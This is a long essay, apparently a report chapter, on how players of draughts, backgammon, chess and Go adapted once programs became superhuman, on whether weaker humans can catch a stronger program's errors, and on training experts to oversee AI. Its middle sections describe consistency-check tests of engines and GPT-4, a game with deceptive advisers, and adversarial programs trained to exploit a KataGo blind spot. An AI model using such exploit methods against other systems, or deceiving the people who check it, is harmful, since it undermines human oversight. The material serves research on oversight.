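Marion Tinsley, a mathematician, lost only three games of draughts between 1950 and 1991. The program Chinook earned the right to challenge him for the world championship in 1990, and he narrowly won their match in London in 1992. He withdrew from the rematch in 1994 because of illness and died eight months later, so nobody knows whether the 1994 version of Chinook was better than he was. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player.

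The 2007 proof that perfect play leads to a draw changed little for those players. Grandmasters had believed it for decades, and Schaeffer and colleagues found only unimportant errors in published human analysis when they compared it with the proof's main lines. The proof is also too large for anyone to memorize. Its stored part has about 10 million positions, and to follow a line beyond them, a computer has to search for about two minutes and consult the endgame database. The Checker Maven's *Checkers Has Been Solved* (2007), written for players, joked that anyone with a very powerful computer and an enormous database could now draw all their games.

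Draughts had a problem with draws well before engines became superhuman. From the normal starting position, two experts can play lines they both know and agree to a draw. Organisers therefore introduced balloted openings, choosing the first three moves at random. Opponents usually play the same opening twice, once with each colour, so that a bad opening doesn't put either at a disadvantage. Tinsley defended a title under this rule in 1987, two years before the Chinook project began.

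The ballot forces players to handle positions they wouldn't choose, but it doesn't stop them from preparing. Over 100 of the about 300 three-move openings duplicate others, so players have fewer than 200 to study over a career. Shuffled chess has 960 starting positions and far more possible play from each.

Experts still drew most of their games. Don Lafferty, a leading player of the 1980s and 1990s, drew 66 of 78 games in his two title matches with balloted openings and 78 of 91 in his four matches without them, about 85% in each case. He faced different opponents, so the similar rates don't show that balloting had no effect, but draughts with balloting still had more draws than chess, where players drew between 62% and 75% of games in recent title matches. Two strong draughts programs drew 620 of the 624 games they played against each other in 2004.

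It is harder to say whether draughts lost players, and when. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that millions of people enjoyed the game and that it had numerous annual tournaments, but gave no counts. The game had therefore survived a decade of superhuman programs, though it may have shrunk. Its frequent draws predate those programs. To find out whether a decline began before Chinook and whether it sped up afterwards, one could compare entries to the main national tournaments before 1990, between 1996 and 2007, and after the proof.

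### What backgammon players learned from TD-Gammon

A backgammon player can win after a bad move or lose after a good one, so experience is a poor guide to which opening plays are best. If one play is better than another by 0.02 of the stake per game, and results typically vary by about one stake, a player would need roughly 20,000 games with each to detect the difference with reasonable confidence.

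By the early 1980s, experts had agreed on how to play some opening rolls. With a 4 and a 1, for example, many used the 1 to put a single piece on their own five-point, a valuable place to hold. The opponent could hit it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, but if they missed, the player could secure the point next turn. TD-Gammon, which had learned from about 1.5 million games against itself by 1993, rated it better to use the 1 to separate the two pieces furthest from home. Experts tested this play and adopted it, and the older one largely disappeared for this roll.

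Backgammon players could check the program's evaluation with a rollout, in which a computer plays from the same position many times with different dice and averages the results. A common length is 1,296 games, or 36 × 36, which covers every combination of the next two rolls once. If the results have a standard deviation of one stake, the average has a standard error of 1/√1,296, or about 0.03 stakes. Separating two close plays takes more games or a method that reduces the effect of luck.

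The program doing the rollout doesn't need to be very strong. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a paper from the 1990s, describes tests with simple networks, one of which played about as well as a human beginner. When a computer chose moves by playing out each option many times with that network on both sides, it played about as well as TD-Gammon without extra lookahead. On a set of 800 positions, rollouts cut the average loss per move to a quarter or less. Rollouts can still give wrong results if the program handles one type of position badly, because it repeats the same mistakes in game after game.

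Bots also use that average loss, or error rate, to grade people. It works like the Decision Quality Index in Go, but uses expected winnings instead of win rate. Someone who gives up 0.01 stakes on each of 25 moves has lost a quarter of a stake in expected winnings over that game, regardless of the dice rolls.

Researchers could use error rates to study backgammon experts as they have studied chess and Go professionals, but there seems to be no comparable long record of graded play. Such a record would need every roll as well as every move. The revised openings are good evidence that experts learned something specific from programs, but how much they improved overall is unknown. There also doesn't seem to be a reliable long-term count of tournament attendance.

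Memorised play is less of a problem in backgammon than in chess or draughts, because the dice add chance on every turn, while the ballot in draughts randomises only the opening. After the first move, each turn has 21 possible rolls, and by the third roll the game can have reached about 25,000 different positions.

### Whether solving a game drives players away

Draughts is the only one of these three games that anyone has solved by proving the result of perfect play, so even a clear fall in its tournament numbers after 2007 would be a single case. Shogi and Go have fared very differently in Japan, and since both are unsolved, solving can't explain the difference.

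There is also little reason to expect a proof alone to put people off. By 2007 draughts players had lived with an unbeatable program for about a decade and expected the answer. A solution would matter more if people could remember it well enough never to lose, as most adults can in noughts and crosses. Draughts experts had come close to that by studying one another's games, so they changed the opening rules. Players of gomoku, or five in a row, did much the same. Without restrictions the first player can force a win, so tournaments use opening rules that remove most of the advantage.

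## Whether people can correct a program stronger than they are

People can catch some mistakes made by an engine that would easily beat them, usually when the mistake breaks a rule they can check or when another program has already shown them where to look. They rarely do it by judging moves better than the engine does.

### Human–engine teams in chess

In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult an engine. He recalls in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3. The engines caught their tactical slips, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

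In 2005 the chess site Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. Their own ratings were about 1700 and 1400. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1700 can expect to score about half a point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2600.

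Kasparov credited their method, especially their skill in getting the computers to look deeply at the right positions. He concluded that weak players with machines and a good process had done better than a strong computer alone, and better than strong players with machines and a worse process.

This is one result from one tournament with short matches, though people often cite it as a reason to keep humans working alongside AI. Nobody had the grandmasters try the amateurs' method, so it is unclear whether a better process, luck or better use of hardware explains the result. Engines in 2005 were also only just overtaking the champions and still had weaknesses that an attentive amateur could learn.

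The advantage of human-engine teams over engines alone shrank as engines improved. Kevin Kelly wrote in *Wired* in 2014 that teams had won 53 games and engines alone 42 in that year's main freestyle event. In a similar event in 2017, an engine playing alone finished first. These events were small and the entrants' computers differed, so the results show roughly when the advantage faded but not how large it was.

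A person improves an engine's play only by overruling it correctly, which gets harder as the engine makes fewer mistakes. In a hypothetical case, an engine chooses a bad move in one position out of 20, and its human partner notices half of the bad moves but also objects to 2% of the good ones. The partner then objects rightly in 2.5% of positions and wrongly in 1.9%, so 57% of the objections are correct. If the engine improves until it errs in one position out of 1,000, and the partner is as perceptive as before, only about one objection in 40 is correct. The partner can therefore become a liability to the team without losing any skill.

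### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Its competitions are the longest-running test of what people add to an engine's play.

People now add very little that shows in the results. In recent world championship finals, players have drawn well over four fifths of their games. A final usually has 17 players who each play one another once, for a total of 136 games. If they draw 90% of them, only about 14 games have a winner, and at 97% only about four do. One or two wins can then decide a title after two years of play, and organisers may need a tie-break formula to separate players with equal scores. Some of these wins come from accidents, such as an opponent entering the wrong move.

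Correspondence players say they contribute by choosing openings that lead to complicated positions and deciding which lines the computer should analyze overnight. They also look for positions that engines misjudge. The classic example is a fortress, in which one side has more pieces but no way to break through. An engine may keep showing a large advantage for that side even though a person can see that the game is a draw.

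The draw rate alone can't show how much this work is worth. Careful analysis makes almost no difference if a player who simply copied the engine's first choice would also draw nearly every game. But if such copying sometimes loses to a well-prepared opponent, the draws may result from skilled work on both sides. To find out, organisers could enter unattended engines under ordinary names and compare their scores with those of human players on similar hardware.

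### Catching an engine in a contradiction

A weaker player can also check whether an engine's evaluations are consistent. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for pairs of chess positions that must have the same value under the rules. If an engine scores the two very differently, anyone who knows the rules can tell that at least one score is wrong, even without knowing which.

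They used four tests. If a player has only one legal move, the score should be the same before and after it. If there are no pawns on the board and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the score. In any position, swapping White's and Black's set-ups should leave the player to move with the same chances. Finally, when the engine plays its own recommended move, the score should hardly change, because the earlier score was already based on best play.

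The main test subject was Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman open-source engine. It searched 400 positions before scoring each board from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 meaning a draw. The boards without pawns were artificial, and the rest came from a database of real games.

| Test | Positions | Scores more than 0.25 apart | Scores more than 0.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
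| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. Once Black had made the move, the estimate fell to zero, because White could now force checkmate. Stockfish, which searches differently, also produced contradictions on every type of test.

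Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. If that trend continued, cutting failures to a hundredth would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search. Fluri and colleagues also used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions worse. For some of the largest contradictions, it found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

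Running the tests takes little chess skill but a lot of computing. An amateur can understand every rule in the table but couldn't find 40 contradictions among 400,000 positions by hand. Passing the tests also proves little, because a useless engine that scored every position as a draw would never contradict itself.

Fluri and colleagues tried the same approach on language models, which have since improved a great deal. They asked GPT-4 for the chance that an event would happen and, separately, for the chance that it would not. In 10.9% of cases, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Instructing the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less consistent. Training a system to pass known tests may therefore fix only what those tests measure.

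### Choosing between advisers

People who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge which of several advisers to believe. *Deception Chess* describes a game set up to test this. One player faced the chess engine Komodo 12 with help from three human advisers, one who was honest and two who wanted the player to lose. An outsider assigned the roles at random and revealed them only to the advisers. Because most of the advisers were dishonest, the player couldn't rely on the majority and had to weigh their arguments.

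A single game can't show how well players recognise honest advice. If players who guess win half their games and players who can recognise honest advice win three quarters, it takes about 30 games to tell the two groups apart with reasonable confidence. The experiment also needs games without advisers and games in which all the advisers are honest, because the player might have won or lost anyway.

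A dishonest adviser has an advantage in chess because one lie at the critical moment can lose the game, even if the rest of the advice is sound. If a game has ten positions in which the wrong advice would lose, and the player picks the honest advice 90% of the time, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the player picks it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

An honest adviser's best defence is a line of moves that the player can follow. A player can easily check on the board whether a move loses the queen in three moves, but it's harder to check whether a move weakens the dark squares, and a weaker player has little besides the adviser's manner to go on. The method should therefore work best for mistakes with quick, concrete consequences. Suspicion also has a drawback, because a player who doesn't trust anyone may refuse even a pause to have the notation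 explained.

### A blind spot in Go programs

The clearest case of people beating a superhuman program in even games came from a flaw that another program found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues report training a program specifically to beat KataGo, rather than to play Go well in general. It learned to exploit positions in which KataGo misjudges a group of stones that forms a ring. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo treated the ring as safe when the opponent was about to capture it, and losing those stones decided the game.

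The program that beat KataGo was poor at ordinary Go. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's page of annotated games, includes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, also judged that a person would have had a large advantage there, but he thought a human could easily see and avoid the later trap. KataGo repeatedly failed to avoid it, even when it searched ten million positions for each move.

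Pelrine then studied the method and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that he won 14 of 15 games. He was far weaker than the professionals who had been losing to such programs for years, so his wins came from knowing where the flaw was.

Professionals who studied with KataGo for hours a day hadn't brought this weakness to general attention. They had little chance to notice it, because rings of this type seldom arise when both sides are trying to play well. Another program could find it by playing huge numbers of strange games and keeping whatever worked. A person could then understand the weakness, exploit it and recognise it in other programs.

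Repairing the flaw took longer than explaining it. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested whether the repair worked. A retrained attacking program still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developers then added more positions, including some from that program's games. Another attacking program beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Both programs used variations on the ring, and people could still handle the positions easily.

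The lower success rates suggest the extra training made the flaw harder to exploit, though the two tests used different amounts of search. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that the obvious versions of the exploit no longer work against KataGo. He expects many other weaknesses remain, and points out that this one became famous partly because it was so simple. Other errors may be much harder for people to understand, even when shown an example.

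### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026 tested how well a top professional could do against a superhuman program without relying on a known flaw of this kind. Morse says the ring played no part in the match. Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves according to Segye Ilbo, and won the other two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

Shin, playing Black, began each game with two stones on the board. White normally receives a komi of about 7.5 points but here got only half a point, so Shin kept about seven points for moving first as well as the extra stone. Morse puts the total advantage at 18 to 18.5 points, while Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) ("Korean player Shin Jin-seo beats the AI KataGo") puts it at about 17.

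By Morse's figure, Shin gave up about 14 points of his lead in the second game and seven in the third. Neither Morse nor Shin believes that Shin could have held KataGo level as Black in an even game without komi, though Morse notes that he might have in theory, because moving first is also worth roughly seven points. Shin told Kim Eun-young that even games are still out of reach and that people can barely hold on at their best.

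The conditions also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while he thought. Some settings designed for handicap games were reportedly turned down. In the forum thread *KataGo new run*, KataGo's developer, lightvector (2020), explains that the program normally looks for moves that work against an equally strong opponent. In handicap mode it plays more aggressively, on the assumption that the opponent will miss things. Morse thinks this mode would have made the second game harder for Shin and might have kept him from winning it. The sponsors say they will strengthen the settings next year.

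Headlines can leave out these details. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had beaten it years earlier by using the ring. Cheon's (2026) *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* ("Humanity's representative Shin Jin-seo overcomes AI with two stones") makes the narrower claim that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, and it mentions the handicap.

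It was still an impressive result, since professionals lose about 90% of their online games at this handicap. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three less than 3% of the time, and a player with a 30% chance would do so about 22% of the time. Shin probably had better odds than the usual online player because he is stronger and had hours to think, but three games are too few to tell how much better.

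He won by using what he knew about the program as well as his skill at Go. In the second game he chose a long, complicated corner sequence after memorising the correct replies by studying with KataGo. The sequence filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and accepted small losses to simplify the position. According to the news agency Yonhap, his win rate at the start of that game was 99%, but that figure assumes engine-level play by both sides, and professionals usually lose from the same start.

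The first game went wrong partly because Shin misread the program. KataGo's first move was so unusual that he thought the program was trying to exploit him. He played too cautiously, then overcorrected and started a fight he couldn't win. Yangcheng Evening News describes a related difficulty. When an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponents assume it has an answer ready. They are usually right, but someone who always assumes this will never punish a real mistake.

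### Errors people can see and errors that need a tool

Morse thinks Shin was at least as good as KataGo at reading, which means working out a sequence of moves in advance. The program was much better at judging the positions at the end of those sequences. Shin could see two lines that both seemed to win by seven or eight points without being able to tell which was better. He had noticed the same weakness in January 2019, when he was 18. After losing to the Korean program HanDol, he told Aju News that there had been "a big difference in judgment".

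An expert should therefore be best at catching errors that a concrete sequence of moves exposes, such as a capture the engine has overlooked. The ring in Go is one example. A chess fortress is similar, since a person can check each way of breaking through and find that none works. Errors of judgement are much harder to catch. By Morse's account, people usually lose to KataGo through many small mistakes of perhaps 0.2 points each, while a one-point mistake is already almost severe for Shin. Nobody can reliably see a difference of 0.2 points by looking at the board.

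Professionals sometimes say that KataGo is wrong. Morse told Lantz that Shin, commenting on his own championship games, has occasionally called KataGo's recommended move an error and given a move he considers correct. Shin may well be right, but Morse didn't say how often anyone had checked. Morse himself once studied a game that KataGo played against itself and thought it had overlooked a clever move some 50 moves ahead. The engine's records showed that it had taken the move into account and chosen that line as the hardest one for its opponent.

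To measure how well experts spot an engine's mistakes, a researcher could ask professionals to mark moves they believe are wrong, mix these with moves they accept, and have the engine analyse all of them for far longer than usual. The share of objections that the analysis confirmed would show whether the professionals' doubts are worth acting on. But the longer analysis could repeat the original mistake, as KataGo's did with the ring. Researchers can avoid relying on the engine's judgement in some Go endgames, where a separate program can compute the exact result, and in chess positions with few pieces, for which complete databases exist.

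Training might help experts recognise some of a stronger program's errors of judgement, since the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts got better at finding moves they would normally have dismissed. But finding errors in positions that people never play will probably require an automated search, because an expert can't spot an error in a position that has never come up.

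## Why people kept learning: the games compared

Tournament chess and live poker have grown since programs overtook the professionals, while shogi and Go have lost most of their Japanese players since 2009. In the table, "strong" means that long-running counts or large sets of graded games support the entry. "Weak" means that the entry rests on interviews, a small sample or a rough measure, and "missing" means that there seems to be no usable record. The labels rate the evidence for what happened, not for whether engines caused it.

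| Game | Participation | Skill | Originality of play | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Up (strong) | Up, especially among juniors (strong) | Openings slightly more alike online (weak) | Little sign of loss (weak) |
| Go | Down in Japan (strong), unclear elsewhere (weak) | Up in the opening (strong), little change later (weak) | New moves come earlier, but corner play is more alike (strong) | Lee Sedol stopped, others found new goals (weak) |
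| Poker | Live poker up (strong), online unclear (weak) | Probably up among professionals (weak) | New bet sizes (weak) | Money still attracts players, some enjoy it less (weak) |
| Shogi | Down in Japan (strong) | Missing | Openings slightly more alike (weak) | Some professionals still choose openings to suit their style (weak) |
| Draughts | Still played, but no counts (weak) | Missing | Missing | Missing |
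| Backgammon | Missing | Some opening plays better (weak) | One standard play replaced another (weak) | Missing |

The motivation column has the weakest evidence, although it matters most for explaining why people kept learning. Researchers have graded millions of moves but have rarely asked ordinary players why they still play.

### Rank among people

Human-only contests are the best explanation for why champions carried on. Kasparov stayed at the top of the rating list for eight years after losing to Deep Blue, because the list ranked only people. Go and shogi professionals can still win every title they could win before, and poker professionals can still win money from other people.

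All six games have contests between people, so they can't explain why some games grew and others shrank. In Japan, Go kept its professional titles but lost most of its amateurs. These contests probably do more to keep existing competitors than to attract new ones.

Players also don't seem to need complete protection from engine cheating. Chess.com closes well over 100,000 accounts a month for cheating, yet online chess has grown much faster than club chess, where cheating is harder. Perhaps players only need to believe that most of their opponents are honest. Trust may matter more in poker, where cheats take other players' money.

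### Enjoyment

Most players never had a chance of becoming champion, so they lost nothing when machines surpassed the champions. Stafford compares chess with live music, which people still go to hear although they have almost unlimited recordings at home. The comparison explains casual chess well, and also amateur poker, whose players lose money on average and presumably think the fun is worth it. It explains less about the professionals who win that money.

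Enjoyment is hard to test as an explanation, because the argument is circular if the only evidence that people enjoy a game is that they play it. The Japanese leisure survey offers a partial check, because it separately records who would like to play. In 2025 there were 82 shogi players for every 100 people who wanted to play shogi, while the equivalent figure for Go was only 38. People who want to play Go may have no one to play with, or may find it hard to start.

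Enjoyment is a better explanation for why people kept playing than for why they kept learning, because people can enjoy a game for decades without getting better at it. Riedl and Bogert found that 71% of the Lichess players they followed never asked the engine to analyse any of their games against bots.

### Cheaper training

A weekly chess lesson at $100 costs $5,200 a year, while Stockfish is free. An engine doesn't replace everything a teacher does, but the savings help explain why chess players, Go professionals and backgammon experts improved once they had programs to study with. The savings explain participation much less well, since Go players also have free engines and Go still lost players in Japan.

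Cheaper training may not help people who care mainly about rank. If every player in a club gains 100 Elo points, each finishes in the same place as before and has to keep studying to stay there. An engine gives these players an advantage only while their rivals lack one or use theirs badly. People who want to understand the game, or who once lacked access to good teachers, benefit even when everyone else improves too.

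### The internet

The internet probably caused much of the growth in online chess, but other factors have also helped chess. In *Why chess still fascinates us*, García (2026) points to the growing number of countries that use the game in education.

Online poker before solvers went on sale is the closest comparison for how chess might have grown with the internet but without engines. Average peak traffic at PokerStars rose more than fourfold between October 2006 and April 2011, so a game can grow quickly online even when its players have no superhuman program to study with. But poker offers the chance to win money, so chess might not have grown as fast.

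The internet explains less about the other games. Go and shogi players could also find opponents online, but both games lost Japanese players. Live poker grew while online poker struggled. The internet also doesn't explain why Go professionals' openings improved only after 2016.

The internet and enjoyment therefore probably affected how many people play more than engines did, while cheaper training had more effect on how well serious players play. All six games had human-only contests, so comparing them can't show how much those contests matter. Two hobbies that had none give some idea of what can happen without them.

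### Decompilation and old ciphers

Hobbyists who decompile a video game rebuild its source code from the finished program. The code lets them study the game, modify it or run it on a new machine. The website decomp.dev tracked dozens of these projects. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* describes a percentage meter that rose slowly towards 100% as volunteers recreated each of a game's functions. A game of moderate size could take a group of volunteers years.

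In October 2026 the site's founder, Luke Street, announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Street as saying that the meter had motivated people "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort", but had become a "hollow numbers game" for people who just wanted to see the number rise.

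Something similar happened to people who solve historical ciphers. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ones, and in the autumn of 2026 people using AI cracked most of them within about a month. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless," and Tomokiyo himself was excited but had mixed feelings about how easy it seemed, according to *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

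Unlike chess, these hobbies produce a lasting result. Once someone publishes the solution to a coded letter from 1809, nobody else can be the first to read it, whereas chess players can start another game immediately. This difference explains the code-breaker's reaction well. That reaction also resembles Lee Sedol's later reason for retiring, that he could no longer lead the way in Go.

What happened to decompilation suggests that volunteers wanted more than the finished code, because otherwise they should have been pleased to get it sooner. Street accepts that AI can speed up the work when people guide and review it. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), he objects to people who copy a group's unfinished project and have AI "finish" it, contributing little to the original. Others rush out barely working PC versions while the volunteers are still decompiling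 the game. Street also says that decompilation was primarily research into how the games work, and that someone who has AI produce a quick PC version needn't understand the code at all.

Volunteers were vulnerable to this because they shared their unfinished work. Chess players have no joint project that a stranger with an engine can take over. Damage to the community therefore seems the best explanation for decomp.dev, but it fits the ciphers less well. Carter Church, the engineer and newcomer who used AI to read the 1809 letter, still asked an established expert, Tomokiyo, to check the solution.

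The lack of a human-only contest probably made things worse in both hobbies. Street could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly human work, so a rising percentage no longer measured people's effort. A separate section for human work might have kept the percentage meaningful, but volunteers write code at home, where nobody can watch them as an arbiter watches a chess player. Games may have an advantage because they can keep a person's achievement separate from a machine's. This supports the explanation from rank, but the evidence is only two cases, both reported within weeks of the change. A site's closure also doesn't show that its users have given up the hobby.

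Church felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction" on seeing the solution, but had needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. People may keep enjoying a hobby after AI takes over the difficult part, without learning the skill it used to require.

### Motivation after AI help

Experiments outside games suggest that AI help can make later work without it less appealing. *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies with more than 3,500 participants, who did ordinary office tasks such as drafting an email, brainstorming or writing a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone, while others did both alone (Braun, 2025, *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*).

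AI improved people's work on the first task. But when they moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Both measures stayed fairly steady among people who had worked without AI throughout.

Wu and colleagues suggest that motivation fell because AI removes the demanding parts that make a task interesting and weakens people's sense of control. The second reason doesn't fit the timing well, because participants' motivation fell when they went back to working alone, which is also when they regained their sense of control. A contrast effect seems more likely, in which writing an email feels duller just after a machine has written one. The figures are also self-reported and come from tasks that the researchers set, so someone who chose to take up chess may react differently.

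*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) studied what people did after losing AI assistance. In its reading experiment, 85 people lost their AI assistance before the last three problems, and 83 worked without it throughout. The AI group solved 76% of those three problems, and the other group solved 89%. The AI group skipped 8%, so skipping could explain at most 8 of the 13 percentage points between the groups, and the AI group must also have got more answers wrong. In the paper's mathematical tasks, people who had used AI also solved fewer problems and skipped more.

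In some classroom studies, by contrast, students became more motivated when they used AI. *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity* found that primary school pupils became more interested in reading after an activity in which AI gave them personal guidance and generated discussions with imaginary classmates. The study took place in one school and did not assign pupils at random. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites several studies with similar results, including one in which Iranian students of English became more motivated and wrote more accurately with help from ChatGPT.

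These results needn't conflict. In the reading activity, AI guided pupils who still had to read, whereas in the office tasks it wrote much of the text. Chess players can use an engine either way, as an opponent or as a source of moves. In the experiment by Poulidis and the Bastanis, club players with a help button played fewer training games. This result is the most relevant to the games because it measures how much people practised. It also suggests that engines could have reduced motivation if tournaments had allowed players to use them.

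Kasparov is hopeful that people can benefit from AI without giving up the habits of thought that citizens of a democracy need. Judit Polgár, a Hungarian grandmaster, and Ernő Rubik, who invented the Rubik's Cube, are more worried. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026), they argue that solving a puzzle is a joy even though robots do it more efficiently, and that people risk losing the experience of thinking, failing and discovering. In ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026), Hassabis, a strong chess player himself, worries that individuals or states will use AI for harm and that AI itself may go rogue, dangers that chess engines never posed.

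### Games that left no record

Researchers mostly study games that have thrived, since these have large databases, busy websites and sponsors. Chess has all of these, while draughts and backgammon have hardly any usable counts. A game that players abandoned after a program mastered it may have left little data to study.

Studying thriving games more often than declining ones can badly distort the results. Suppose programs mastered 20 games, of which ten then thrived and ten declined. If researchers studied six of the thriving games and one of the declining ones, 86% of the games they studied would have thrived, compared with half of all 20. Researchers do sometimes study declining games, such as Go and shogi in Japan, but both are still large enough to support professionals.

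The same problem arises within each game. Someone who quit chess at 16 because the engine was always stronger produces no more games for researchers to grade. Lee Sedol is unusual among those who stopped, because people wanted to know his reasons.

For hobbies, the bias probably runs the other way, toward failures. The closure of decomp.dev made the news because something had gone wrong, and a group that carried on alongside AI would have attracted less attention.

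A fairer test would choose the games before looking at what happened to them. Researchers could list every board and card game in which a program had overtaken the best people by, say, 2000, and count tournament entries for the ten years before and after that date. The list would include Othello, because the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997. For smaller games, the counts may survive only in club newsletters and tournament programmes.

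## What this implies for keeping experts who can oversee AI

A chess tournament pays players according to how they finish against other people, so a stronger engine doesn't change the prize. An employer, however, pays for what a person adds to the machines it already has. Suppose a trained worker's output has a quality of 80, the machine's has a quality of 60, and the employer pays for the difference of 20. If the machine improves to 90, the worker's pay falls to zero, even though their work is as good as before.

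This leaves out the value of catching the machine's errors. A machine that does better work on average can still sometimes fail badly, and a less capable expert may notice. Suppose one job in 1,000 contains an error that costs $1 million, and an expert who reviews every job catches half of these errors. The review is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500 a job, minus the cost of false alarms. If the review costs $200 and false alarms cost little, it is worth doing.

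A single employer may still not pay for it. If customers and other firms bear 70% of the losses, the review saves the employer only $150 a job. An employer with 100 jobs a year would also encounter such an error only about once a decade, too rarely to tell a good checker from one who approves everything. And the employer may lose whoever it trains. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains this with the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because rivals can hire the workers afterwards.

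### Who pays for training

Juniors have usually covered the cost of their training by doing routine work. Silicon Continent gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. AI can now do much of this kind of work. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models how this affects the bargain between experts and novices, in which the novice works for low pay and the expert passes on knowledge gradually, because a novice who learned everything at once would leave.

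In the model, training stays at least as profitable as it was before AI if the "expertise leverage ratio" is above e (about 2.72). In the revised version, this ratio is a fully trained person's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

A simplified calculation shows why e appears. Suppose a trained person produces X a year, people discount future income at a rate r, and novices earn nothing until their training ends after T years. With s years left, a novice will stay only if their present skills would earn no more than X·e^(−rs) elsewhere. An expert who teaches just slowly enough to satisfy this condition collects output worth

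T × X × e^(−rT)

over the whole training, discounted to its start. This is largest when T = 1/r, and the novice then begins by producing X/e, or about 37% of a trained person's output.

At a discount rate of 25% a year, training lasts four years without AI. An AI that can do the work of someone at 30% of full output changes nothing, because novices already start above that level. If the AI reaches 60%, novices' work is worth nothing until the expert has brought them up to 60%, which leaves the expert less to teach in exchange for labour. Training then lasts about two years, and the expert's income from it falls by 17%. At 90%, training lasts five months and the income falls by 74%. Trainees in this simplified version still learn everything, and sooner, but an expert with any costs may stop taking trainees.

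The key assumption is that novices have only their labour to offer in exchange for training. Chess players don't depend on this exchange, since engines are free and parents or pupils pay for lessons. At work, a machine that outperforms even trained people would leave a novice with nothing to trade, unless someone pays for checking the machine's work. AI can also raise the ratio, if it makes experts more productive faster than it catches up with novices.

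*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automation changes whom novices learn from. In the model, novices become as skilled as the expert they work for, so the best experts matter most, because each trains several successors. Automation lets these experts do the same work with fewer novices, so the other novices work for weaker experts and learn less.

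Suppose eight of ten novices work for an expert with a skill of 100 and two work for an expert with a skill of 60. If each novice eventually matches their expert, the next generation's average skill is 92. If automation moves four novices from the better expert to the weaker one, the average falls to 76, although nobody has lost a job. Output rises immediately, but the loss of skill appears only when the novices become experts. The result can reverse if automation saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more novices.

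Ide assumes that novices acquire this knowledge only by working alongside an expert, and that they can't borrow to pay for a place with a better expert. The first assumption fit Go better before engines, which now let players test ideas at home. It isn't clear that AI can teach a surgeon's or a negotiator's habits in the same way. Ide cites evidence that junior workers have done relatively badly in occupations more exposed to AI, but offers only anecdotes to show that graduates are moving to weaker firms.

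*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about the general knowledge that a whole community shares. A good decision needs both this knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they don't consider that benefit to others when they decide how hard to study. AI advice on the particular case gives them less reason to study.

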